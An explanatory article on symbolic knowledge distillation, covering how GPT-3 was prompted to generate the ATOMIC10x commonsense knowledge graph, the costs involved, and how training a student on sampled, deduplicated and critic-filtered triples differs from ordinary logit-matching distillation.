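# Symbolic knowledge distillation: turning a language model's commonsense into a knowledge graph, and how this differs from ordinary model distillation

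## What are commonsense knowledge graphs and model distillation?

Symbolic knowledge distillation trains a small language model using a large one. The large model, or teacher, writes out part of what it has learned as short, readable statements. A filter removes the weak statements, and the small model, or student, trains on the rest. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* and applied it to commonsense, meaning the everyday causes, motives and consequences that people know but rarely write down.

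Symbolic knowledge distillation combines two older ideas, commonsense knowledge graphs and model distillation. A commonsense knowledge graph is a large collection of commonsense statements. Before 2021, people wrote most of the reliable ones. In model distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one.

### Triples and relations

A knowledge graph is a set of triples. Each triple has a head, a relation and a tail. In the graphs that matter for this method the head is usually an event, and the tail is something a person would infer from it. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, built a graph of this kind around events such as "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". One of its triples is:

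(PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, xNeed, PersonX needs to put the coffee in the filter)

The relation xNeed means that the tail has to happen before the event. The relation xAttr describes how PersonX comes across, and for the same event its tail is "PersonX is helpful". PersonX is a placeholder for anyone who does the action. Together, the triples form a graph, with events and inferences as nodes and relations as labelled links between them.

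West and colleagues worked with seven relations about causes and effects. Six come from ATOMIC, and the seventh, HinderedBy, comes from its successor, ATOMIC 2020 (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020, *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*). They illustrate the first six with a single event, "X gives Y gifts".

| Relation | What the tail describes | Example tail for "X gives Y gifts" |
|---|---|---|
| xAttr | how others see X, given the event | generous |
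| xReact | how X feels afterwards | good about oneself |
| xEffect | what X does, or what happens to X, as a result | gets hugged |
| xIntent | why X did it | to be thoughtful |
| xWant | what X would like to do next | to hug Y |
| xNeed | what X had to do or have first | buy the presents |
| HinderedBy | what could stop the event | for "X adopts a cat": X is allergic to cats |

Commonsense triples like these are reasonable default guesses rather than settled facts like the name of a capital city, so checking their quality means checking whether people find them reasonable. Someone can give a present out of guilt and get no hug. When Hwang and colleagues had people rate triples about social situations, most of those that passed were rated "sometimes" or "likely" true, not "always" or "often" true. Further information can also overturn a triple. Being unable to read would plausibly hinder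 someone from writing stories, unless we know that they have already written some.

### Why people wrote the graphs by hand, and what it cost

Sap and colleagues collected about 24,000 common event phrases from stories, books, a Google list of frequent word sequences and the idioms in Wiktionary, and replaced the people in each phrase with PersonX, PersonY and so on. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for more than 12 dollars an hour. For each event and relation, up to three workers each wrote up to four answers, in their own words, to a question such as what PersonX would probably want to do next. Some relations do not fit every event (people do not intend to catch a cold, for example), so for those the workers first decided whether the question applied. This produced 877,108 triples over nine relations. Other workers checked the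 answers for a random subset of events and judged 86.2% of them valid.

Extracting the triples from existing text would have been cheaper, but text is a poor record of commonsense because people leave out what everybody knows. TransOMCS, a graph of 18.48 million triples that another group extracted automatically from parsed web sentences, illustrates the problem. In a comparison by Hwang and colleagues, human raters accepted 41.7% of a sample from TransOMCS and 91.3% of a sample from ATOMIC 2020.

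ATOMIC 2020 has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. Hwang and colleagues reused the triples from ATOMIC and added 172,000 selected from ConceptNet, an older graph mostly about objects and word meanings. They paid workers an average of 15 dollars an hour to write the rest. To collect hindrances, they rephrased each event as a wish ("X wants to adopt a cat") and asked workers why it might not happen. They asked for personal reasons (the allergy), circumstances (no pet shop nearby) and social reasons (a landlord who forbids pets). The answers gave more than 100,000 triples. The graph is still in use. *MMCOMET* (2026), for example, pairs nearly a million of its triples with images.

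West and colleagues estimate that the roughly 609,000 triples in ATOMIC 2020 that use their seven relations cost about 40,000 dollars, or 6 cents each, a figure they consider conservative. That is not much money for a research resource, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of triples, and everyday situations have no obvious limit. Ten million triples at 6 cents each would cost about 600,000 dollars. Hwang and colleagues concluded that hand-built graphs will never cover every situation a language system might meet, and they proposed judging a graph partly by what a model can learn from it.

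### COMET: completing triples for new events

*COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) took GPT, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 710,000 triples from the ATOMIC knowledge graph. Given a head and a relation, such as "PersonX goes to the mall" and xIntent, the model had to predict the tail, "to buy clothes", one word or piece of a word at a time. Only errors in the tail counted during training. Afterward, the model could generate tails for events that were not in the graph.

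Bosselut and colleagues tested COMET on events that did not occur in its training triples. When the model gave a single guess, choosing the most probable next word at each step, workers found 77.5% of its tails plausible, against 86.2% of the human-written ones. With ten guesses for each event and relation, the average fell to 56.5%. The same architecture without the earlier training on ordinary text reached 49.5% on the ten-guess test, so some of what COMET produced came from that text rather than the graph. More than nine in ten of its tails were phrases already in the training triples. COMET was mostly matching familiar inferences to unfamiliar events, which is useful but narrower than inventing new ones.

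Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ATOMIC 2020 and larger models. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), produced acceptable tails 36.6% of the time without training on triples and 72.5% of the time after it. The strongest COMET, built on BART, which has about 400 million parameters, reached 84.5%. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, reached 73.0% with only a few examples in its prompt.

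Hwang and colleagues suggest that a language model may already encode much of this commonsense knowledge, and that training on a graph's triples helps the model express it. Their experiments do not settle whether this is true. If it is, a large enough model might be able to generate whole triples as well as complete partial ones.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. This makes every probability positive and the total 1.

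Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Temperature is a number, *T*, that divides every logit before the softmax. With *z* for the logits and *q* for the probabilities, the full formula is

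$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them and a higher one narrows the gaps, but the words keep the same ranking. In the toy example, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at *T* = 0.5, while at *T* = 10 all four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. People generating text with a language model use low temperatures to avoid improbable words, whereas distillation uses high temperatures.

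### Training a student on soft probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to train a small network to behave like a much larger system. The most accurate systems of the time were very large networks, or ensembles that averaged the predictions of several networks, and both took too much computation to run for large numbers of users. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, trace the aim to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006, who generated synthetic data from a teacher and trained a student classifier on it. Hinton and colleagues added a general way of using the teacher's probabilities.

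Classifiers usually learn from a single correct label for each example. For an image of a BMW, the target is 1 for "BMW" and 0 for everything else. A trained teacher model instead assigns a probability to every class. It may give "BMW" a probability close to 1, but it will still give "garbage truck" a higher probability than "carrot". Hinton and colleagues argue that these small differences among the wrong answers hold much of what the teacher has learned about how to generalise.

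Suppose the teacher's logits for one such image are 10, 4 and −2 for the three classes. Real distillation uses the same arithmetic as this invented example.

| Class | Teacher's logit | Single correct label | Teacher's probability at *T* = 1 | Teacher's probability at *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.786 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.175 |
| Carrot | −2 | 0 | 0.000006 | 0.039 |

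Under the single label, a garbage truck and a carrot are equally wrong, whereas the teacher gives them different probabilities at both temperatures. At *T* = 1, the truck is about 400 times as probable as the carrot, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they have almost no influence on training.

If an untrained student sees a picture of a car, it might give each of the three classes (car, truck and carrot) a probability of one third. A training step then lowers the logit of each wrong class in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. (There is also a factor of 1/*T*, the same for all classes.) With the single label, the gap is 0.333 for both the truck and the carrot. With the teacher's probabilities at *T* = 1, the gaps are almost the same, at 0.331 and 0.333. At *T* = 4 they are 0.158 and 0.294, so training lowers the carrot's logit almost twice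 as much as the truck's, and the student starts to learn that a car is more like a truck than a carrot.

Hinton and colleagues call the teacher's softened probabilities soft targets. The procedure is to run the teacher over a set of examples at a high temperature, record the soft targets, and train the student at the same temperature to minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each class and *q* the student's. Where the correct labels are available, a second term with a smaller weight pulls the student towards them. Once training is over, the student runs at a temperature of 1. At very high temperatures the whole procedure amounts to making the student's logits equal to the teacher's, apart from a constant shift, which is one reason for the name logit-matching distillation. It is the ordinary kind of distillation.

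The best-known test of distillation used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, the probabilities it produced at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. The large network had trained on images shifted by a pixel or two. The smaller network had trained on none, so the soft targets must have passed on some of the benefit.

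In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still trained on the teacher's soft targets for the other digits, which gave a small probability of "3" to some 2s and 8s, depending on their shape. At first it got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mainly because it had learned that a 3 almost never occurs. After they raised its overall tendency to answer "3" by a fixed amount, it got only 14 wrong. They chose that amount by looking at test performance, so the 98.6% success rate is somewhat inflated. Even so, the student must have learned the shape of a 3 from the soft targets, because the ordinary labels for its training examples never included one.

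Language models can be distilled in the same way, with the next token in place of the class. At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the student learns to match these probabilities. Google trained smaller models in the Gemma 2 family this way (*Gemma 2*, 2024), and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the next generation with distillation. Versions of the method differ in how they measure the mismatch between the teacher's and student's distributions. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that the student cannot change.

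Training a student to match its teacher's output probabilities does not always help. Swift and Psounis took a pretrained student with 1.4 billion parameters and briefly trained it further with a larger teacher. Matching output probabilities alone left its average score on nine benchmarks nearly unchanged, at 0.423 compared with 0.424 before. Also matching the teacher's internal activations, and using a different measure of mismatch, raised the score to 0.436. The method also requires the teacher's logits, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many commercial models do not provide them.

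Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, which leaves no record a person could read. Symbolic knowledge distillation instead uses written statements, such as "X needed to buy the presents", so a person can read each one and remove it before the student trains on it.

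## How does a language model write a knowledge graph and train a smaller model from it?

In a 2021 paper, West and colleagues built their graph in two rounds of text generation. GPT-3 first generated a large set of events as heads, then generated tails for every event under each of the seven relations. They trained the student on the resulting triples. The paper's appendix includes the prompts for several relations, which end with the same event, "Alex makes Chris wait", a convenient example to follow through the pipeline.

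OpenAI ran its GPT-3 model on its own servers and charged for access to several sizes of it. The relevant ones here are Davinci, the largest, and Curie, the next largest. Neither was specially trained to follow instructions. Each took a piece of text, called the prompt, and continued it. To get a commonsense triple from such a model, a researcher has to write a prompt that would naturally continue with one.

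West and colleagues did this with few-shot prompting. A few-shot prompt contains several finished examples of a task followed by an unfinished one, which the model tends to complete in the same pattern. The examples affect only the text the model generates after that prompt and don't change its parameters.

### Generating the events

The prompt for events is a numbered list of ten events with no instruction above it, followed by the line "11. Event:" for GPT-3 to complete. West and colleagues found that numbering the examples made GPT-3 follow the pattern more closely.

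The ten events came from a pool of 100 that West and colleagues had picked from ATOMIC 2020 for their quality. Each time they generated text, they drew ten at random and put them in random order. Their printed example includes "PersonX looks at flowers", "PersonX never gets angry" and "PersonX unloads an atomic bomb". There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten events from 100, so the prompt almost never repeated, which probably helped keep the output varied.

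Suppose Davinci completes the eleventh line with "PersonX makes PersonY wait". It generates this phrase one token at a time, and two settings affect which tokens it can output.

One setting controls nucleus sampling, which draws the next token at random while excluding the improbable ones. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest from the top whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities to total 1, and draws from them. West and colleagues set *p* to 0.9. In the toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" had probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 after "So long and thanks for". The first three add up to 0.92, so the program drops "that" and rescales the others to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them nonsensical at any given point, and without a cut-off the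 model would occasionally pick one of those. Always taking the most probable token would also avoid the nonsense, but the same prompt would then produce the same event every time.

The other setting is a pair of penalties against repetition, the frequency penalty and the presence penalty. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives the formula. If the model has already generated token *j* a total of *c* times, its logit changes from *z* to

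$$z_j - c_j\,\alpha_{\text{frequency}} - [c_j > 0]\,\alpha_{\text{presence}}$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the token has occurred at all and 0 if it has not. West and colleagues set both penalties to 0.5. A token's logit therefore falls by 1 after it has occurred once, by 1.5 after it has occurred twice, and so on. If "all" had already occurred once in the toy example, its logit would drop from 1.2 to 0.2 and its probability from 0.44 to 0.23, before any nucleus sampling. The penalties work only within a single output, though, and can't stop the model from generating the same event again in response to another prompt.

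After removing repeats, West and colleagues had 165,000 events from Davinci. They reported 6,200 for ATOMIC 2020, which would make their set about 27 times as large. That figure looks too low, because ATOMIC alone had about 24,000 events and ATOMIC 2020 reused its triples. The real increase may be closer to sevenfold.

### Generating the tails

The event "PersonX makes PersonY wait" now needs tails for xAttr, xEffect, xIntent and the other four relations. West and colleagues wrote a template that expresses each relation in plain English, because a label like "xAttr" would be of little use to a model trained on ordinary text. They revised the templates repeatedly, checking small samples of the output by hand. They also replaced PersonX and PersonY with names drawn at random from a short list, because this improved the quality of the tails. Most of the names, such as Alex, Jamie and Riley,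 are common for both men and women.

These are parts of three of the prompts:

| Relation | Instruction at the top | One of the finished examples | End of the prompt for "Alex makes Chris wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAttr | "Next, how are people seen in each situation?" | "Jamie moves to another city. Jamie is seen as adventurous." | "Alex is seen as" |
| xEffect | "Next, what do situations make people do?" | "Jamie lifts weights. As a result, Jamie has sore muscles." | "As a result, Alex" |
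| xIntent | "For each situation, describe the intent." | "Jamie works all night. Jamie intends to meet a deadline." | "Alex intends" |

As the last column shows, the wording matters because English grammar steers the model towards the right kind of tail before the examples have any effect. After "Alex is seen as", the sentence needs a description of Alex, and after "Alex intends" it needs something Alex means to do. For the xNeed relation, the template in the body of the paper begins each answer with "Prerequisites: For this to happen, X needed". The version in the appendix opens differently, so the templates evidently went through more than one draft.

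These prompts begin with an instruction, unlike the event prompt. West and colleagues found that quality increased greatly when they described the task and when they joined each event to its tail in natural language. This finding comes from practical experience, and the paper includes no measurements of how much each choice contributed.

Suppose that the model completes "Alex is seen as" with "inconsiderate". Putting the placeholders back in gives the triple

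(PersonX makes PersonY wait, xAttr, inconsiderate)

and sampling again from the same prompt might give "rude", "busy", or "rude" a second time. West and colleagues generated ten tails for each event and relation, with the same sampling settings as before.

The paper is less clear about the examples in these prompts. According to the main text, each prompt had ten, sampled from a set of 100 that people had written. But the xIntent prompt in the appendix has only seven, and the appendix's list of what varied at random in this step includes the names but not the examples. This matters because a model can copy from its examples, so if they stayed the same for all 165,000 events, phrases from them could turn up in the graph more often than they otherwise would. For instance, one of the seven xIntent examples is about Rowan, who wants to start a business and "intends to be self sufficient", and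 one of the generated triples in the paper has X taking up new employment with the intent "to be self sufficient". A single match proves little, though, especially since that is a sensible reason for taking a job.

### Why Curie generated the tails

Davinci generated the events, but Curie generated all the tails. West and colleagues explain that about 12 million generations with Davinci would have taken too much computation and money, and that they designed the templates specifically for Curie.

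Before September 2022, GPT-3 cost 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for Davinci and 0.6 cents for Curie, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*. The xAttr prompt for "Alex makes Chris wait" has about 130 words, and so at least 130 tokens. Pairing each of the 165,000 events with each of the seven relations required 1.155 million such prompts. If the others were about as long, sending each one once would have cost at least 900 dollars with Curie and 9,000 dollars with Davinci, not counting the generated text. Sending each prompt to Curie ten times, once per tail, would have cost at least 9,000 dollars. That is more than West and colleagues' estimate for building the entire graph, so they presumably generated all ten tails from one submission of each prompt.

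OpenAI never published Curie's size. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, estimated it by running OpenAI's commercial models on four standard tests and comparing their scores with the original GPT-3 paper, which gives model sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short description, Curie scored 68.5%. The GPT-3 paper reports 67.4% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 70.9% for one with 13 billion. Scores on the other tests also suggested about 6.7 billion parameters for Curie and 175 billion for Davinci. EleutherAI calls this evidence suggestive but not ironclad, because OpenAI may have been adjusting its models all along.

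West and colleagues describe their student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, as 100 times smaller than its teacher. That is about right if the teacher is Davinci. But the student is trained to produce tails, and Curie generated the tails it learned from. If EleutherAI's estimate is correct, Curie is only about four and a half times as large as the student.

### From 11.6 million generations to 6.46 million triples

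The number of generations follows from the design:

$$165{,}000 \text{ events} \times 7 \text{ relations} \times 10 \text{ tails} = 11{,}550{,}000$$

West and colleagues then removed duplicates and degenerate outputs, such as those with fewer than three characters. This left 6.46 million triples, or 56% of the total. They named the graph ATOMIC10x because it has roughly ten times as many triples as ATOMIC 2020 for the same relations.

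For an event like "PersonX makes PersonY wait", the seven prompts produced 70 tails. On average about 39 of them survived, or between five and six for each relation. The average hides a good deal of variety. These are some of the triples that West and colleagues picked out to show what the graph contains:

- (X learns to type fast, xNeed, to have taken typing lessons)
- (X is not well liked, xReact, lonely)
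- (X steals his grandfather's sword, xEffect, is punished by his grandfather)
- (X sings a song, HinderedBy, X can't remember the lyrics)
- (X takes care of a monkey, xAttr, kind)

The tails are all unsurprising, as they should be in a commonsense graph. Some of the heads are odder. A crowdworker asked for an everyday event probably wouldn't come up with the grandfather's sword, but the inference about it is reasonable.

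Removing the duplicates also discards a rough sign of which tails Curie gave the highest probability. If Curie completed "Alex is seen as" with "rude" four times out of ten and "busy" once, the graph contains each of those triples once, so the student's training data doesn't show that "rude" was the more frequent answer.

West and colleagues call GPT-3 with a prompt the loose teacher, because nothing checks whether its statements are true. After GPT-3 generates the triples and before the smaller model trains on them, a critic scores each one. The critic is a classifier trained on human ratings, and the researchers discard triples that score below a chosen cut-off. GPT-3 and the critic together make up the critical teacher.

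### Training the student

The student is GPT-2 XL, which Hwang and colleagues had already trained on ATOMIC 2020. West and colleagues used the same model, so they could compare their graph with ATOMIC 2020 without a difference in architecture affecting the results.

The student learns the same task as COMET, completing the tail of a triple. For the triple that ends with "inconsiderate", training raises the student's probability for that word and lowers its probabilities for the alternatives. If the word were a single token and the student gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss would be −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. At a probability of 0.2, the loss would be about 1.6. For a longer tail, the losses for each token add up.

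The target is 1 for the token in the graph and 0 for every other token, like the single correct label for the picture of a BMW. Curie computed a probability for every token in its vocabulary while generating the tail, but the student is not trained on those probabilities. It can still learn that an event has several reasonable tails, because "rude" and "busy" are targets in other triples with the same head and relation.

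West and colleagues trained the student model for one epoch, or one pass through the graph's 6.46 million triples, using the default settings of Hugging Face's Transformers library. They call the resulting model COMET-distil. They trained two more students on versions of the graph that the critic had filtered to 4.4 million and 2.5 million triples.

Once trained, COMET-distil needs only the event and the relation, with no instructions or examples, whereas Curie needed a prompt of about 130 words to describe Alex. COMET-distil is also small enough for a research group to run on its own hardware instead of paying OpenAI for each request. But this training covered only completing triples for these seven relations.

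The graph has also outlasted the models that generated it. OpenAI shut down both Davinci and Curie on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* list. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the original generation step with the same teachers, but anyone can still train a new student on ATOMIC10x because West and colleagues released the triples. Ordinary distillation would allow this only if someone had saved the teacher's probabilities before the shutdown.

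### What it cost, and what people still supplied

West and colleagues estimate that ATOMIC10x cost about 6,000 dollars, against about 40,000 dollars for the comparable human-written part of ATOMIC 2020. ATOMIC10x also has many more triples, so each one cost about 0.1 cents, against 6 cents in ATOMIC 2020. The 0.1 cents is an average over every generated triple, including the false ones that the critic is meant to remove. Counting only the 2.5 million triples that pass the strictest filter raises the cost to about 0.24 cents each.

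The saving grows with the size of the graph because people do most of their work before large-scale generation starts. At 0.1 cents each, ten million triples would cost about $10,000, compared with $600,000 if people wrote them.

No person wrote the 6.46 million triples, and in that sense the project's web page is right that the pipeline "does not require human-authored knowledge". But people supplied knowledge at several other points. The 100 seed events came from ATOMIC 2020, a graph written by crowdworkers. People also designed the seven relations and wrote the examples in the prompts for tails, and the researchers wrote and revised the seven templates. Crowdworkers rated 10,000 of the generated triples to provide training data for the critic.

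These contributions cost little. At 6 cents per triple, 100 examples cost 6 dollars, and a separate set of 100 for every relation would cost 42 dollars. West and colleagues paid the raters 17 cents per task, and each task covered several triples, so the 10,000 ratings for the critic cost less than 1,700 dollars. The researchers' own time is harder to price, and some of their work would not carry over to another project. For example, when they tried two other language models in place of GPT-3, they had to make simple adjustments to the procedure to get better output.

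The contributions determine what kind of graph comes out, so they matter more than their price suggests. GPT-3 generated events about PersonX because all ten examples in its prompt were events about PersonX, and it generated causes, motives and obstacles because the templates were written to elicit them. For a subject with no equivalent of ATOMIC, a researcher would first have to decide which relations to include, then write good examples of each and find people able to judge the results. Hwang, Sap and their colleagues had already done much of that work for everyday commonsense.

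## What passes from teacher to student?

West and colleagues present symbolic knowledge distillation as a form of ordinary distillation with the same mathematical objective. This is right in principle, because a student trained on random samples of a teacher's text learns, on average, what it would learn from the teacher's probabilities. But their pipeline alters the samples in several ways before training, and each alteration changes what the student learns.

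### The sum over all texts

Both methods start from the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution, $P_t$, and the student's, $P_s$:

$$H(P_t, P_s) = -\sum_{y} P_t(y)\,\log P_s(y)$$

Here *y* is a possible output, and the sum covers all of them. It is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the sum has ten terms. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ texts of exactly five tokens, roughly the length of a tail. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that with no limit on length the number of texts is infinite, so in general nobody can compute such a sum exactly for two neural language models.

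Ordinary distillation avoids the problem by comparing the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities at each position in a given text, which takes only as many terms per position as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, call this word-level distillation and note that its objective differs from the sum over whole texts. The student learns how the teacher would continue existing pieces of text, which is not quite the same as learning which texts the teacher would produce. The difference mattered to Kim and Rush because they worked on machine translation, where one wrong word early in a sentence can lead to more errors.

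### Using only the likeliest text

Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for complete translations. They could not sum over every possible translation, so they replaced the teacher's distribution with its single most probable translation. Finding that translation exactly is also infeasible, so they approximated it with beam search, which builds a sentence word by word while keeping only the few most probable partial versions. They ran the teacher on the training sentences and trained the student on its translations as if people had written them. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes this procedure as ordinary distillation over whole sentences with the temperature approaching zero, which gives the most probable sentence a probability of 1 and every other sentence 0.

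A single translation covers very little of the teacher's distribution. When Kim and Rush took the most probable word at each step, the resulting sentence had on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability for English and German, and 2.3% for Thai and English. The five best translations together had only 2.8% and 3.8%. The student's distribution was much more concentrated. For English and German, its top translation had 16.9% of its probability, compared with 0.9% for a student of the same size trained on human translations.

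They regard this as an advantage because a small network then uses its limited capacity on the translations that matter. That seems reasonable when the user wants one good translation. But a commonsense graph needs several tails for each event, and this method would supply only one for each relation. If the most likely tail were false, the graph would have no other tail for that event and relation.

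### Turning the sum into an average

West and colleagues sample from the teacher instead. In the cross-entropy, $P_t(y)$ acts as a weight, and it is also the share of the time that the teacher would generate *y*. The sum is therefore the average of $-\log P_s(y)$ over texts that the teacher generates at random:

$$H(P_t, P_s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_t}\left[-\log P_s(y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for that average. With *N* sampled texts, the estimate is

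$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_s(y_i)$$

which is the usual loss for training a language model on a collection of text. Nobody has to record any of the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush had already given the same identity in a footnote, but they found that the likeliest translation worked well enough in practice.

An invented example shows why the two approaches agree. Suppose that for "PersonX makes PersonY wait" and the relation xAttr, the teacher can generate only three tails: "rude" (probability 0.5), "busy" (0.3) and "punctual" (0.2). "Punctual" is false. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each tail is a single token and that an untrained student gives each one a probability of one third.

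If the targets are the teacher's probabilities, the student's probabilities minus the targets give gaps of −0.167 for "rude", 0.033 for "busy" and 0.133 for "punctual", and a negative gap raises the logit. If the target is a single sampled tail, the steps are much cruder. A sample of "rude" gives gaps of −0.667, 0.333 and 0.333, and a sample of "punctual" pushes the student just as hard towards the false tail. But the teacher samples "rude" 50% of the time, "busy" 30% and "punctual" 20%, so the average gaps are again −0.167, 0.033 and 0.133.

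The agreement holds only on average. Ten samples have about a 9% chance of splitting exactly five, three and two, and about an 11% chance of containing no "punctual". Amini and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and proved that, if the texts come from the teacher, comparing the full next-token distributions at every position gives the same expected value as using only the sampled tokens, with variance that is never higher. So matching logits along the teacher's own text and training on that text estimate the same quantity, but matching logits is less noisy. This equivalence fails if the logit matching uses text from elsewhere, such as web pages, because training then covers passages that the teacher might rarely generate.

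Sampling also works for single tokens. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) wanted to store a teacher's probabilities once and reuse them. Storing all of them for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, so they tried storing only a few tokens per position. When they drew about 12 different tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, the student's training step differed in direction by only 4 degrees from the step computed with the full distribution. The difference was 58 degrees when they kept the 12 most probable tokens instead, and still 30 degrees with the top 300. Keeping only the top tokens teaches the student that no other token ever occurs, so it becomes overconfident about the ones that remain.

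West and colleagues could not match GPT-3's logits because OpenAI did not provide the full distribution. OpenAI's developer guide describes an option that returns log probabilities for the generated tokens and a limited number of the most likely alternatives. But Anshumann and colleagues found such short lists misleading, so random samples were probably the better source even where that option was available.

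### Where the equality breaks

West and colleagues correctly state that their sampled objective "exactly equals" the cross-entropy in the limit under pure sampling from the teacher, but they did not use pure sampling.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding that pure sampling produced incoherent text. When they gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, pure sampling produced a continuation about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a paradisiacal "linguistic thing". Beam search instead repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

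West and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.9, which would keep all three tails in the example because "rude" and "busy" add up to only 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 would remove "punctual" and raise the probabilities of "rude" and "busy" to 0.625 and 0.375. It would remove the false tail only by luck, since nucleus sampling drops improbable tokens whether or not they are true. If the teacher had given "punctual" 0.3 and "busy" 0.2, the same cut-off would have kept the false tail and dropped a true one.

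The penalties against repetition distort the distribution less obviously, by making tails that repeat a common word rarer than the teacher's own probabilities would imply. In the tail "to go to the shop", for example, once the model has generated the first "to", the two penalties together lower the logit of the second by 1, which cuts its odds to 37% of what they were.

One can defend the equality by treating truncation and penalties as defining a different teacher. The samples then come from that altered teacher, and training minimises the cross-entropy with it. West and colleagues take roughly this view, since their term "loose teacher" covers GPT-3 together with its prompt and truncated sampling. This defence is reasonable for sampling, although it means the student learns to match something other than GPT-3.

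Removing duplicates is harder to explain in this way. Once they are removed, "rude", "busy" and "punctual" each appear once, so the student can do no better than give each a probability of one third. Drawing more samples brings the student closer to the teacher if duplicates are kept, but can take it further away if they are removed, because a tail that the teacher generates once then counts as much as one it generates fifty times. A tail with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing among ten samples and a 63% chance among a hundred, so with enough samples every rare mistake would have the same weight as "rude".

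Some information about frequency survives because West and colleagues removed repeated triples rather than repeated tails, so the same tail can appear under many events. The graph has 1,033,123 triples for xReact but only about 2,000 different tails, so each tail appears about 500 times on average. From these a student can learn which feelings are common and which ones usually follow a certain kind of event. HinderedBy has 1,028,092 triples and about 874,000 different tails, or about 1.2 uses of each, so the student can learn almost nothing from exact repetition about which obstacles Curie gave a high probability.

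### The teacher multiplied by the critic

The critic makes a further change, this time on purpose. West and colleagues define the critical teacher as a product:

$$P_t(x) \propto P_L(x \mid p)\cdot A(x)$$

$P_L$ is the loose teacher, *p* is the prompt, and *A* is the critic's output for the statement *x*, which is 1 if the critic predicts that *x* is correct and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products have to be rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the products are 0.5 for "rude", 0.3 for "busy" and 0 for "punctual". Dividing them by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

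Sampling from this product doesn't require knowing the loose teacher's probabilities, only generating statements from the loose teacher and discarding those the critic rejects. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) explains that accepting or rejecting samples by a yes-or-no check gives exactly the product distribution. The KL divergence between the product and the loose teacher's original distribution is minus the logarithm of the share of samples that pass. Here the share is 0.8, so the divergence is 0.223.

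The product also keeps the ratios between the surviving statements. "Rude" is five-thirds as probable as "busy" both before and after the filter. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that the filtered distribution has the smallest divergence from the original of any distribution that contains only valid outputs. An even split between "rude" and "busy" would be just as valid, but its divergence from the loose teacher is larger, at 0.255. These results assume the check is correct, but a real critic makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejected "busy", the student would train on "rude" alone.

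For the three tails, the possible training targets are as follows.

| What the student trains on | "rude" | "busy" | "punctual" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities, as in logit matching | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The likeliest tail only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure samples, duplicates kept | about 0.5 | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |
| Pure samples, duplicates removed | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Duplicates kept, then filtered by the critic | about 0.625 | about 0.375 | 0 |
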